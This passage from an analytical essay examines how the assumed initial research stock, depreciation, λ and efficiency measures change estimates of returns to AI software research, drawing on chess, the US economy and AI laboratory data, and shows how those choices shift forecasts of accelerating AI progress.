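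a = λ × (growth rate of I) − β × (growth rate of A)

and rearranging this gives

r = growth ratio / (1 − a / (λ × growth rate of I))

When a is zero, r equals the growth ratio, which is 1.5 in the invented field. The flow there grows at 0.2 and λ is 1. If the growth rate of efficiency rose from 30% to 33% over a year, a would be about 0.1, the denominator would be about 0.5, and r would be about 3. Current measures of AI progress are not precise enough to reliably distinguish 30% growth from 33%.

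Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio is also right without balanced growth if research flow keeps rising and λ is very large. When λ is large, the latest and largest flows make up almost all of the accumulated total of I^λ, so earlier research has little effect. In the invented field, the initial stock would make up less than 1% of the year 5 total if λ were 5, compared with 37% when λ is 1 and 55% when λ is 0.6. Most estimates of λ are 1 or lower, so this result does little to justify using the ratio, and Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough calculations.

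### Subtracting the stock away

Efficiency at any date satisfies A^β = βθK. Subtracting the value at one date from the value at a later one removes whatever the stock held at the earlier date, and leaves only the research done in between. Dividing two such differences also removes θ:

(A(2)^β − A(0)^β) / (A(1)^β − A(0)^β) = research from date 0 to date 2 / research from date 0 to date 1

Here "research" means accumulated I^λ. An analyst who knows λ and has three readings of efficiency can solve this for β.

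In the invented field, efficiency is 1 at the start, 2.12 after two and a half years and 4.48 after five. The field does 324 researcher-years of work in the first half of the period and 859 in total, so the right side of the equation is 859/324, or 2.65. The left side is 3.12 when β = 1 and 2.46 when β = 0.5. The two sides match at β = 2/3, so r is 1.5.

This calculation doesn't state an initial stock, but it implies one. A^β rose by 65% between the start and the middle reading, and 324 researcher-years produced that rise, so the initial stock must have been 324/0.65, or about 500 researcher-years. The method is equivalent to estimating the stock and r jointly, and it is just as fragile. A 10% error in the middle reading would still move r to about 1 or about 3.5, depending on the error's direction. If the middle reading were 17% too low, no positive β would fit, which amounts to an infinite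 initial stock.

The method also needs a value for λ. Under balanced growth, a wrong λ does not affect the estimate of r, because the estimate of β shifts in proportion. But if the field's staff never changes, the right side of the equation is the same for every λ. The readings then determine β, and r is λ divided by β. If β is 2/3, assuming that λ is 1 gives an r of 1.5, and assuming that it is 0.6 gives 0.9.

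Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1, partly because they measure research by spending divided by a wage. If a field hires less able people at lower pay, this measure already counts them for less. They also suggest that duplication may matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a single year. They add that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and they repeat their main calculations with λ at 3/4. The wage argument does not apply to AI estimates that use headcounts, which count every employee equally.

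### Comparing two periods

Bloom and colleagues instead measure β from research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the number of researchers. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, research productivity equals θ × A^(−β), so it falls as efficiency rises. β is the fall in the logarithm of research productivity divided by the rise in the logarithm of efficiency.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the density of computer chips has always grown at 35% a year. Research productivity must then fall as fast as research grows, at 6.8% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Because growth is fixed in advance, β is the inverse of the growth ratio. The assumption implies an r of about 5 and an initial stock worth about 15 years of research at the 1971 rate.

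That is a lot for a technology invented only in the late 1950s, especially since annual research spending on it was presumably lower before 1971. If the stock were worth five years of research at the 1971 rate, the same growth between 1971 and 2014 would give an r of about 3.8. The stock the law requires may differ from the research people did, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points to a lower r.

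When growth varies, Bloom and colleagues compare average growth in an early period with average growth in a late one. Erdil and colleagues object that the formula is exact only for growth at an instant. Short periods make the averages noisy, while long periods introduce a bias that depends on the difference between the efficiency gains in the two periods, relative to the total rise between them.

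The bias is only a few percent in the US economy data, because Bloom and colleagues compare decades nearly a century apart. It would be much larger in a short AI series. Suppose a field has a constant 100 researchers, an initial stock of 250 researcher-years and a true r of 1.5. Over a five-year series, efficiency rises 2.4-fold in the first two years and 1.6-fold in the last two. Comparing those periods gives a β of 0.54 instead of 0.67, and an r of 1.85 instead of 1.5. Erdil and colleagues advise against ever using this method, because the data it needs are enough to solve for β exactly by taking differences.

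### Fitting the law step by step

With many measurements of efficiency, an analyst can use maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The analyst guesses values for β, λ, θ and the amount of random variation. For each pair of consecutive measurements, the law then predicts how much A^β should rise, given the research done in between, and how much that rise could vary by chance. These predictions give a probability for each observed change. A computer multiplies the probabilities together to score the guess, then searches for the guess with the highest score.

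Each step starts from the efficiency observed at that point, so the analyst doesn't need to specify an initial stock. The fitted values still imply an initial stock of A(0)^β / (βθ).

A simpler version uses ordinary regression of the log of the growth rate on log A and log I. It fails if efficiency ever stalls or falls, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression there.

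Maximum likelihood estimates also depend on how the analyst models luck. Luck might be independent across researchers, so that progress becomes smoother as the field grows, or shared by everyone working at the same time, so that it doesn't average out however large the field is. Erdil and colleagues used a third model for both chess and the US economy, in which a year expected to bring twice as much progress also has twice the variance. They report that the choice of model changes the estimates of λ, β and r substantially.

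### Chess and the US economy

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish regularly measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of r is 0.825, based on β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and λ = 0.392 (0.079). The growth ratio of 2.4 is almost three times as high, partly because it is calculated from percentages instead of logarithms. If the 55% growth in efficiency and the 23% growth in daily tests are yearly increases, the continuous rates are 0.44 and 0.21, and their ratio is 2.1. The rest of the gap comes from the starting stock.

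The published results give the exponents but not θ, so the stock implied by the fitted law must be calculated from the exponents and the growth rates. The calculation below assumes that the law passes through the first and last readings, which are eleven years apart.

- Efficiency growth of 55% a year for eleven years is a 124-fold rise.
- Raising 124 to the power 0.476 gives 9.9, so the stock must have grown 9.9-fold.
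- I^0.392 grows about 8.5% a year, so in eleven years the project added as much to the stock as 17.8 years of research at the starting rate.
- That addition is 8.9 times the initial stock, so the initial stock was worth 17.8/8.9, or about two years.

If 55% and 23% are continuous rates, the answer is about 1.1 years. The growth ratio, with the same λ, implies 11 to 12 years. The earlier figure of about four years is too high because it used the average growth of efficiency as the initial growth, while the fitted law has efficiency growing much faster at the start than at the end. With a stock of two years, efficiency's growth rate falls from about 1.06 to 0.26.

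The chess data favour the smaller stock, because maximum likelihood estimation could have produced exponents that fit steady growth but did not. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the version in which research has no effect (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, the version in which research has an effect did modestly better.

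The jump in 2020, when developers added neural networks, accounts for some of the total rise in efficiency, and leaving it out would raise the implied stock. Developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising, which could bias λ in either direction. The estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors below 1, so it does not show that returns in chess are below the threshold for accelerating progress.

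For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, the methods give similar estimates. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research grew 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27, while maximum likelihood gives about 0.25. The table compares the two cases. Its last three rows are calculated from the published exponents and growth rates, using the same method as for Stockfish.

| | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | US economy, 1948–2014 |
|---|---|---|
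| r from the growth ratio | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| r from maximum likelihood | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| Initial stock implied by the growth ratio, in years of research at the starting rate | 11–12 | 15 |
| Initial stock implied by maximum likelihood, in the same units | 1–2 | 9 |
| Doublings of I^λ during the data | 1.3–1.4 | 6.5 |

The two methods disagree about the initial stock in both columns. In the US data, I^λ doubled more than six times, so even a starting stock about 70% larger changes r by only a tenth. Stockfish's tests doubled about three times, but with λ near 0.4, I^λ doubled fewer than one and a half times, so the series is short despite its eleven years of data and 255 readings.

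The agreement in the US case is less impressive than it looks, because the data do little to separate λ from β. Productivity and research both rose fairly steadily, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ between two explanatory series multiplies the effective number of observations for separating their effects by 1 − ρ². Here that factor is 0.05, so the 67 yearly observations separate the effects about as well as 3 would if the series were uncorrelated.

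The fitted β is 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51, and the fitted λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4 across all 100 fits. Among only the fits with a positive λ, it was 0.056, and the median r was 0.251.

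The growth ratio can be fairly reliable for a long, steady series, provided that research drove progress. The data only weakly support that condition, so it needs other evidence.

### A prior on the pace of progress

Most software fields have only one efficiency figure, such as an average doubling time over a decade. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and updates it with the data. This can give an estimate even when there are more unknowns than observations, because the prior supplies information that the data lack.

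They gave λ and β half-Cauchy priors, which are very broad distributions over positive numbers with a median of 1. These priors put r between 0.027 and 37.5 with 90% probability. They set the initial growth rate of efficiency to the growth-ratio value, λg/β, times a multiplier m that has its own half-Cauchy prior.

This is a prior on the initial stock, although the paper does not describe it that way. Putting that growth rate into the formula for the stock gives

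K(0) = I(0)^λ / (β × m × λg/β) = (I(0)^λ / (λg)) / m

which is the balanced-growth stock divided by m. If random variation is ignored, the prior has its median exactly at the balanced-growth value. It gives a 50% chance that the true stock is between 0.4 and 2.4 times that value, and a 90% chance that it is between 0.08 and 12.7 times. The choice of starting value is still there, spread over a wide range instead of fixed at one number.

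Research flow in the four fields is the number of authors publishing on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The table gives the results. The doublings of research flow are not in the paper; they are the efficiency growth rate divided by the growth ratio.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Doublings of research flow | Growth ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
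| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 9 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 2.6 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.5 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 2.1 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error, SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.)

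Computer vision has by far the most doublings and the narrowest interval. Its initial stock soon became a small part of the total, so the wide prior on that stock hardly affects the estimate. Linear programming has the fewest doublings and the widest interval, with a top end more than twelve times the bottom. The other two intervals are also wide, even though the SAT solver data cover 21 years.

Every median is at or below the growth ratio. Erdil and colleagues point out that with only one observation, the method tends to attribute slow progress to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They found the estimates quite sensitive to the prior on the initial pace, as expected if that prior stands in for the unknown stock.

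Some of the inputs are also rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The estimate of 3.54 is therefore a weak basis for claims about software in general, although it is the only one of the four whose interval is entirely above 1.

Epoch AI gives more weight to chess than to any of these four fields because the chess data are much better. It also warns that a value above 1 does not always mean the same thing as in the simple feedback loop. The computer vision figures measure the cost of training a model and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs, but neither set measures the cost of running AI researchers.

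### Estimates for AI since 2025

Forethought bases its estimates of r mainly on growth rates and the results of Erdil and colleagues. It gives most weight to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which language models had similar or higher returns.

Forethought also makes a growth-ratio estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm in one survey improved 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014 the number of American programmers rose about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, which Forethought converts to growth of about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Forethought says to treat with great caution.

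That ratio implies that all the research on algorithms before 1970 equaled about 14 years of work at the 1970 rate. Computing was a young field then and had probably been growing faster. If research had been growing 15% a year until 1970, the stock would have equaled about seven years of work, and r would be about 3.1. An error of that size doesn't change the conclusion that r is above 1. The bigger doubts are whether degrees and programming jobs measure research on algorithms, and how far results for the median algorithm apply to AI.

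Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. Counting improvements made after training, such as better prompting, alongside better training algorithms might double r. Counting new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers could no longer run ever larger experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

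A wrong starting stock could shift the underlying estimates by as much as these adjustments do, but Forethought does not discuss this possibility. The effect would be small for computer vision, because research flow doubled about nine times, but it could be much larger for language models, which have a shorter record.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose growth ratio gives an r of 1, assume that research effort triples each year. They do not raise this rate to reflect the recent surge in OpenAI's internal coding, because spending on that coding is probably still small next to spending on staff and experiments, and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024. Using both rates from the same years is sensible, but it makes their r an estimate for about 2024, when AI systems did little of the research.

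### When progress speeds up

Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to fit the Jones law.

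METR measured how fast models improve, which depends on training compute as well as software efficiency. But if efficiency growth has also doubled, Anthropic is no longer on a balanced growth path, and the growth ratio no longer gives r.

A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. Suppose also that efficiency was tripling each year around the end of 2024, the middle of METR's baseline period. If the growth rate then doubled smoothly by October 2026, efficiency rose about 17-fold in 1.8 years. Because β is 1, that rise makes further gains 17 times harder. For the growth rate to double despite this, research flow must have risen about 35-fold.

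If staff and experimental compute had tripled each year, they would have risen only sevenfold in that time, so AI systems would have had to multiply the research flow by almost five to make up the difference. An analyst would get a growth ratio of 0.8 by counting all of this research, or 1.4 by counting only staff and compute. Both ratios are wrong, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

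If r is instead 2, with λ still 1, a 17-fold rise in efficiency makes gains only about four times harder, and research flow needs to rise 8.3-fold for growth to double. Staff and compute would supply nearly all of that increase, so progress could have doubled in speed with almost no help from AI. METR's judgement that AI help caused most of the speed-up is therefore evidence against an r as high as 2.

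How much it matters depends on how much AI has contributed, which is poorly measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic researchers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate.

The two explanations also imply different starting stocks. An r of 1 requires the research done before the end of 2024 to be worth about 11 months of work at the late-2024 rate, and an r of 2 requires about 22 months. Taking differences or using maximum likelihood could in principle distinguish the two explanations, because neither method requires steady growth. A sudden acceleration also weakens the correlation between research and efficiency that kept λ and β from being estimated separately in the US data. But both methods require a measure of research flow that includes the work AI systems did.

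## Testing an estimate for sensitivity, with figures from AI laboratories

An estimate of r from a short series rests on choices its author may never have mentioned. The way to find out how much they matter is to change them one at a time. The same steps work on an analyst's own estimate and on a published one:

1. Work out the stock-to-flow ratio at the start date. If a source gives only growth rates and λ is 1, the ratio is 1/g.
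2. Pick the lowest and highest ratios that the field's history could support, and estimate r with each.
3. Move the start date a year or so in each direction. Then put it back and leave out the first observations.
4. Change the depreciation rate, the delay and λ, recalculating the initial stock each time.
5. Fit a version in which research has no effect (λ = 0), and check that the version with research does better.
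6. Invent data with a known r, run the method on them and see whether it returns that r.
7. Report the range, with the assumptions behind each end.

### Two years of laboratory figures

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.92), they did as much work from mid-2023 to mid-2025 as the mid-2023 workforce would have done in 5.73 years. If efficiency tripled each year, it rose ninefold over the same two years.

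The growth ratio gives an r of 1.20 and implies an initial stock of 1/0.92, or 1.09 years of work at the 2023 rate. The table compares that stock with a smaller and a larger one.

| Initial stock, in years of work at the 2023 rate | Growth of the stock over two years | r | Implied efficiency growth, first year | Implied efficiency growth, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5-fold | 0.87 | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
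| 1.09 | 6.25-fold | 1.20 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 3 | 2.9-fold | 2.06 | 2.4-fold | 3.7-fold |

A stock of 0.5 years would fit a workforce that grew 7.4-fold a year before 2023, and a stock of 3 years would fit one that grew 1.4-fold a year.

As with the invented field, the bend in the efficiency curve could in principle show which starting stock is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says a recent speed-up is possible, because companies have put more into post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. That slightly favours the larger stock. But the essay's 80% interval for the yearly gain in efficiency runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which is too wide to distinguish 2.5 from 3.7.

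### What a laboratory inherits

Staff counts give a first idea of which research stocks are plausible. The technology news site The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 staff to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic was about two years old when it had 85 staff. If its headcount had only grown until then, it had accumulated less than about 170 staff-years, so its ratio of research stock to annual staff input was below about two.

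OpenAI was about seven years old in February 2023. If its staff had grown 2.5-fold every year, it would have begun with less than one person, so its earlier growth must have been slower. If it began with ten people and grew at a constant percentage rate to 375, its staff would have put in about 700 staff-years. The ratio of staff-years to headcount would then be 1.9, and r would be 1.57.

Neither figure includes the published research and trained recruits that the companies got from outside. A company that had to rediscover the transformer would have needed many more staff-years than were on its payroll, so the payroll total is better treated as a lower bound.

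An estimate that adds outside research to the initial stock should also add it to later years, because outsiders kept working after 2023. The two companies together had about 700 staff in mid-2023. Suppose that 1,000 people elsewhere had by then done relevant work for five years and continued at the same pace.

| What the analyst counts | r |
|---|---|
| The companies' own staff, with the balanced-growth stock | 1.20 |
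| The same, plus 5,000 outside researcher-years in the initial stock only | 4.16 |
| The same, plus outside research both before and after 2023 | 3.08 |
| Outside research before and after 2023, at a fifth of the value of inside research | 1.75 |

Anyone whose research is counted in the stock must also be counted in the flow. The figure of one-fifth in the last row is a guess, but some discount seems right because much published research is of no use to a company training frontier models. Recruits trained elsewhere raise a similar problem. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so their earlier work belongs in the initial stock of a series about Anthropic alone. In a series that covers both companies, OpenAI's payroll already includes that work, so adding it would count it twice.

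For these companies, a ratio of 0.5 is hard to defend. An analyst could reach it by excluding OpenAI's early work on robots and video games, but would also have to exclude nearly all public research. A ratio between 1 and 3 seems more reasonable, which gives an r between 1.15 and 2.06 if efficiency triples each year. The top of that range is less certain than the bottom because nobody has measured how much inherited research was worth.

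### Changing the other choices

The next table shows the results of steps 3 and 4, and then for other growth rates of the research flow. Every row assumes that efficiency triples each year. The rows for depreciation, delay and λ also assume that staff grew 7.4-fold a year before 2023 in the low case and 1.4-fold a year in the high case.

| Change | r, low initial stock (0.5 years) | r, balanced-growth stock | r, high initial stock (3 years) |
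|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.20 | 2.06 |
| Start in 2022 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 1.79 |
| Start in 2024 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 2.52 |
| Start in 2023, but estimate r from the second year only | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 15% depreciation | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Half-year delay | 0.73 | 1.20 | 2.45 |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 2.41 |
| Research flow grows 2.2-fold a year | 0.93 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| Research flow grows 4-fold a year | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.44 |

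The middle column is the same in the first seven rows. An analyst who starts from the balanced-growth stock and tests every other choice will find the estimate robust, but only because these choices cancel out under balanced growth. The tests are informative only when the analyst starts from a different stock.

A λ that fits a few thousand human employees might be much too high for millions of AI researchers, a risk the table doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that progress could be limited by how well those AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

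The last two rows come from newer figures. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Growing from 770 in late 2023 to 8,000 three years later means growing about 2.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the published range. The research staff may be growing more slowly than that, because the plan is part of a push to sell to businesses. Epoch AI found that sales and related work had become the largest category of job postings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

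Compute figures move the estimate in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that compute serves customers, so spending probably overstates the growth of research input, though falling compute prices have the opposite effect. Together, the staff and compute figures give growth-ratio estimates from about 0.8 to 1.4, before any change to the initial stock.

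### The measure of efficiency

The analysis so far assumes a threefold yearly gain. Epoch AI's own best guess is 10-fold once post-training is included, though its author warns that his guess might change from day to day. Other estimates differ even more. The last column of the table gives the initial stock at which r would be exactly 1.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, stock of 0.5 years | r, stock of 1.09 years | r, stock of 3 years | Stock that makes r equal 1 |
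|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 4.6 years |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 0.87 | 1.20 | 2.06 | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 1.83 | 2.51 | 4.31 | 3 weeks |
| 60-fold | 3.25 | 4.47 | 7.67 | less than a day |

The effects of the initial stock and the efficiency measure on r multiply. Increasing the initial stock from 0.5 to 3 years raises r by a factor of 2.4 in every row, and increasing efficiency progress from 3-fold to 10-fold raises it by a factor of 2.1 in every column, so the initial stock matters slightly more over these ranges. Epoch AI expects the change from 3-fold to 10-fold to raise estimates of r "several-fold", which is too much unless research growth also turns out lower. Across Epoch AI's whole interval for efficiency progress, from 2-fold to 50-fold, r changes by a factor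 of 5.6, and the efficiency measure matters much more than the initial stock.

The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute so far, then averages the slopes. Such lines often pass through only a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which used about a fifth of the compute of a rival released a month earlier and matched its capability. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in one month is a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

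Catching up may also be easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude such models and still find very fast progress, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The doubt at the bottom of the table is about where efficiency gains come from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations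 and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a ratio above 20,000.

That extension covers about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, and Epoch AI calls it heroic. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But if Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, some of the gain credited to researchers came from running their old ideas on bigger computers, and an r estimated from the full gain is too high for a case in which compute is fixed. At the 1.5-fold rate, r stays below 1 unless the initial stock was worth more than 4.6 years.

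### A model in which research does nothing

If efficiency tripled every year regardless of research, the growth ratio would still be 1.20, because staff would still have grown 2.5-fold. No estimate made from two growth rates can pass step 5, since a model without research fits those rates perfectly.

Erdil and colleagues think any measure of research input should at least beat this version, but report that often none does. Their chess measure beats it, giving about 16 times as much probability to the last fifth of the observations. They placed the split so that the engine's sudden jump in 2020 fell in the part used for fitting. Otherwise the comparison depended on which version happened to allow more easily for a jump that was not in the fitting data.

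To test an estimate of the returns to research, AI companies would need data in which research and efficiency did not both rise smoothly. A hiring freeze would help, as would a year in which one company grew and another did not. The test should also include training compute as a rival explanation for the efficiency gains, but Cunningham and colleagues cite compute growth of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, about as steady as the growth in staff. Over two years, almost any of these series would fit the rise in efficiency.

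### Testing the method on invented data

Step 6 shows whether a method overestimates or underestimates r. Suppose an invented laboratory has a true r of 1.2, the same staff growth and an initial stock of 3 years. Its efficiency rises 3.6-fold in two years, and the growth ratio is 0.70, which is too low. With an initial stock of 0.5 years, efficiency rises 21-fold and the growth ratio is 1.65, which is too high, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

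Estimating the stock and r together does better if the measurements are exact. Take readings of efficiency in 2023, 2024 and 2025 of 1, 3 and 9, and the method correctly finds a stock of 1.09 years. Now put an error into the middle reading alone:

| Error in the 2024 reading | Estimated initial stock | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too high | 0.46 years | 0.85 |
| 5% too high | 0.87 years | 1.08 |
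| None | 1.09 years | 1.20 |
| 5% too low | 1.39 years | 1.34 |
| 20% too low | 3.4 years | 2.2 |

If errors in that reading follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, about a third of the invented laboratories would give results outside the range between the first and last rows. The method would then be no better than guessing a stock between 0.5 and 3 years. With a standard deviation of 5%, it would be clearly better than guessing.

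Simulation can also show that published standard errors are too small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how easily research compute and staff can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations from four companies. Its standard errors from simulation are about twice the ordinary ones, 0.66 compared with 0.34 in one version of the model and 0.42 compared with 0.18 in the other.

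Erdil and colleagues generated artificial histories from their fitted laws and compared them with the real ones. The simulated US economy looked much like the actual one. This is a fair check on whether the law could have produced the data, but it does little to show whether the fitting method recovers r. Testing that requires simulating data with an r known in advance.

### Reporting the result

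With an initial stock of 1 to 3 years and staff as the only input, a fair summary would be that r is between 1.2 and 2.1 if efficiency triples each year, and between 2.4 and 4.3 if it rises tenfold. If only the small-scale gains count, r is between 0.4 and 0.8. Whether r is above 1 depends mostly on which efficiency measure is right, and a single central figure would hide this. It also helps to give the initial stock at which r equals 1, so that readers who disagree about the laboratory's history can see whether the disagreement changes the answer.

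Published estimates seldom make this easy. The table shows what four of them disclose.

| Source | Start date | Initial stock | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | None; recent growth rates | Not stated; the growth ratio implies 11 months | None |
| Forethought | 2012 for the estimate it weights most | Not stated, though it defines r by cumulative research | None |
| *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* | 2014 to 2023, depending on the company | Not needed; takes its evidence on r from Erdil and colleagues | Mentioned in a footnote, then left out |
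| Erdil and colleagues | 1997 to 2015 for software | Not stated; a prior on the initial pace stands in for it in four fields | None |

Public data will improve slowly without the companies' help. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database of staff, compute and revenue, updated in November 2026, but its staff figures come from company disclosures and media reports and lag behind the revenue figures.

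Cunningham and colleagues would like data on staff numbers, split into researchers and engineers and by seniority, spending on each research input over time, the training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency measured at several scales. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for both would help estimate λ. If managers expected doubling both to speed up progress by half, λ would be about 0.6.

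Two more kinds of data would do most to narrow the range for the initial stock. One is a measure of efficiency against a fixed target, taken the same way every few months and accurate to within about 5%. The other is a count of research staff going back to the company's founding, with a rough figure for the relevant experience recruits brought with them. A company worried about secrecy could publish both as indexes, because r doesn't depend on the units. It could even reduce its hiring history to one number, the research staff-years it had accumulated by 2023 divided by its research staff at that date. Forethought proposes that companies disclose their software progress to trusted third parties, who could check such figures without publishing the rest of the data.

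## What the starting stock does to forecasts of AI progress

An analyst who picks the wrong initial research stock gets two numbers in the forecast wrong. The first is the returns to research, r, which the analyst estimates using the initial stock and which determines whether each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. The second is the stock-to-flow ratio, which determines how long the next doubling takes, because a field whose stock equals ten years of current work needs much longer to double that stock than a field whose stock equals one year.

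### When progress diverges

Suppose AI systems take over all the research on a certain date, compute stays fixed and λ is 1. The research flow then rises in proportion to efficiency, which is itself proportional to K^r. Writing K₀ and I₀ for the stock and flow on the handover date, the flow is

I = I₀ × (K/K₀)^r

The flow is also the rate at which the stock grows. Setting dK/dt equal to this expression, moving the K terms to one side and adding up from the handover gives

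(K₀/K)^(r − 1) = 1 − (r − 1) × (I₀/K₀) × t

If r is above 1, the right side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t = (K₀/I₀) / (r − 1)

The divergence time, when the stock and efficiency would both become infinite, is the stock-to-flow ratio divided by r − 1. If r is 1 or less, there is no such time.

In these forecasts, AI systems take over the invented field at the end of year 5 and at first do as much work as its 272 researchers did. Initial stocks of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 gave r values of 1.01, 1.5, 2.42 and 4.2. The table shows the resulting forecasts.

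| Assumed initial stock | Stock-to-flow ratio at year 5 | Next doubling of efficiency | Thousandfold gain in efficiency | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 27 years | about 600 years |
| 500 (true value) | 5.0 years | 2.1 years | 9.0 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 6.8 years | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 2,000 | 10.5 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

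All four forecasts come from the same five years of data. A larger stock takes longer to double, which delays divergence, but it also raises r, which brings divergence forward. The second effect is much stronger. Between the first row and the last, the stock-to-flow ratio rises 2.6-fold, while r − 1 rises from 0.007 to 3.2.

The errors are also lopsided. With these data, divergence comes no sooner than 2.1 years after the handover, however large the assumed stock. Lowering the stock can delay divergence without limit, and a stock below about 247 gives no date at all. Divergence dates are therefore a poor way to report a forecast when r is near 1. Across the table, the time to the next doubling varies only about twofold, and the time to a thousandfold gain varies about eightfold.

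Taking r from one source and the stock from another makes the forecast worse. If the analyst combined the r of 2.42 with the balanced-growth stock-to-flow ratio of five years, divergence would come after 3.5 years, sooner than in either consistent forecast. When λ is 1, the analyst can catch this mistake by checking whether r divided by the stock-to-flow ratio equals the current growth rate of efficiency. Here 2.42/5 is 48% a year, but the growth rate in the data is 30%.

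### What the toy leaves out

The formula assumes that thinking work is the only input to research. If experiments matter as much and fixed compute limits them, the threshold for r is 2 instead of 1. At that threshold, the invented field never diverges with an initial stock of 250 or 500, but it diverges after 33 years with a stock of 1,000 and after 9.6 years with 2,000. If the true stock were 500, an analyst who estimated it at 2,000 would still forecast an explosion within a decade, although progress would in fact slow down.

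Duplicated work delays divergence but doesn't change the threshold for it. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 1.5, the invented field takes 16.7 years to diverge instead of 10.

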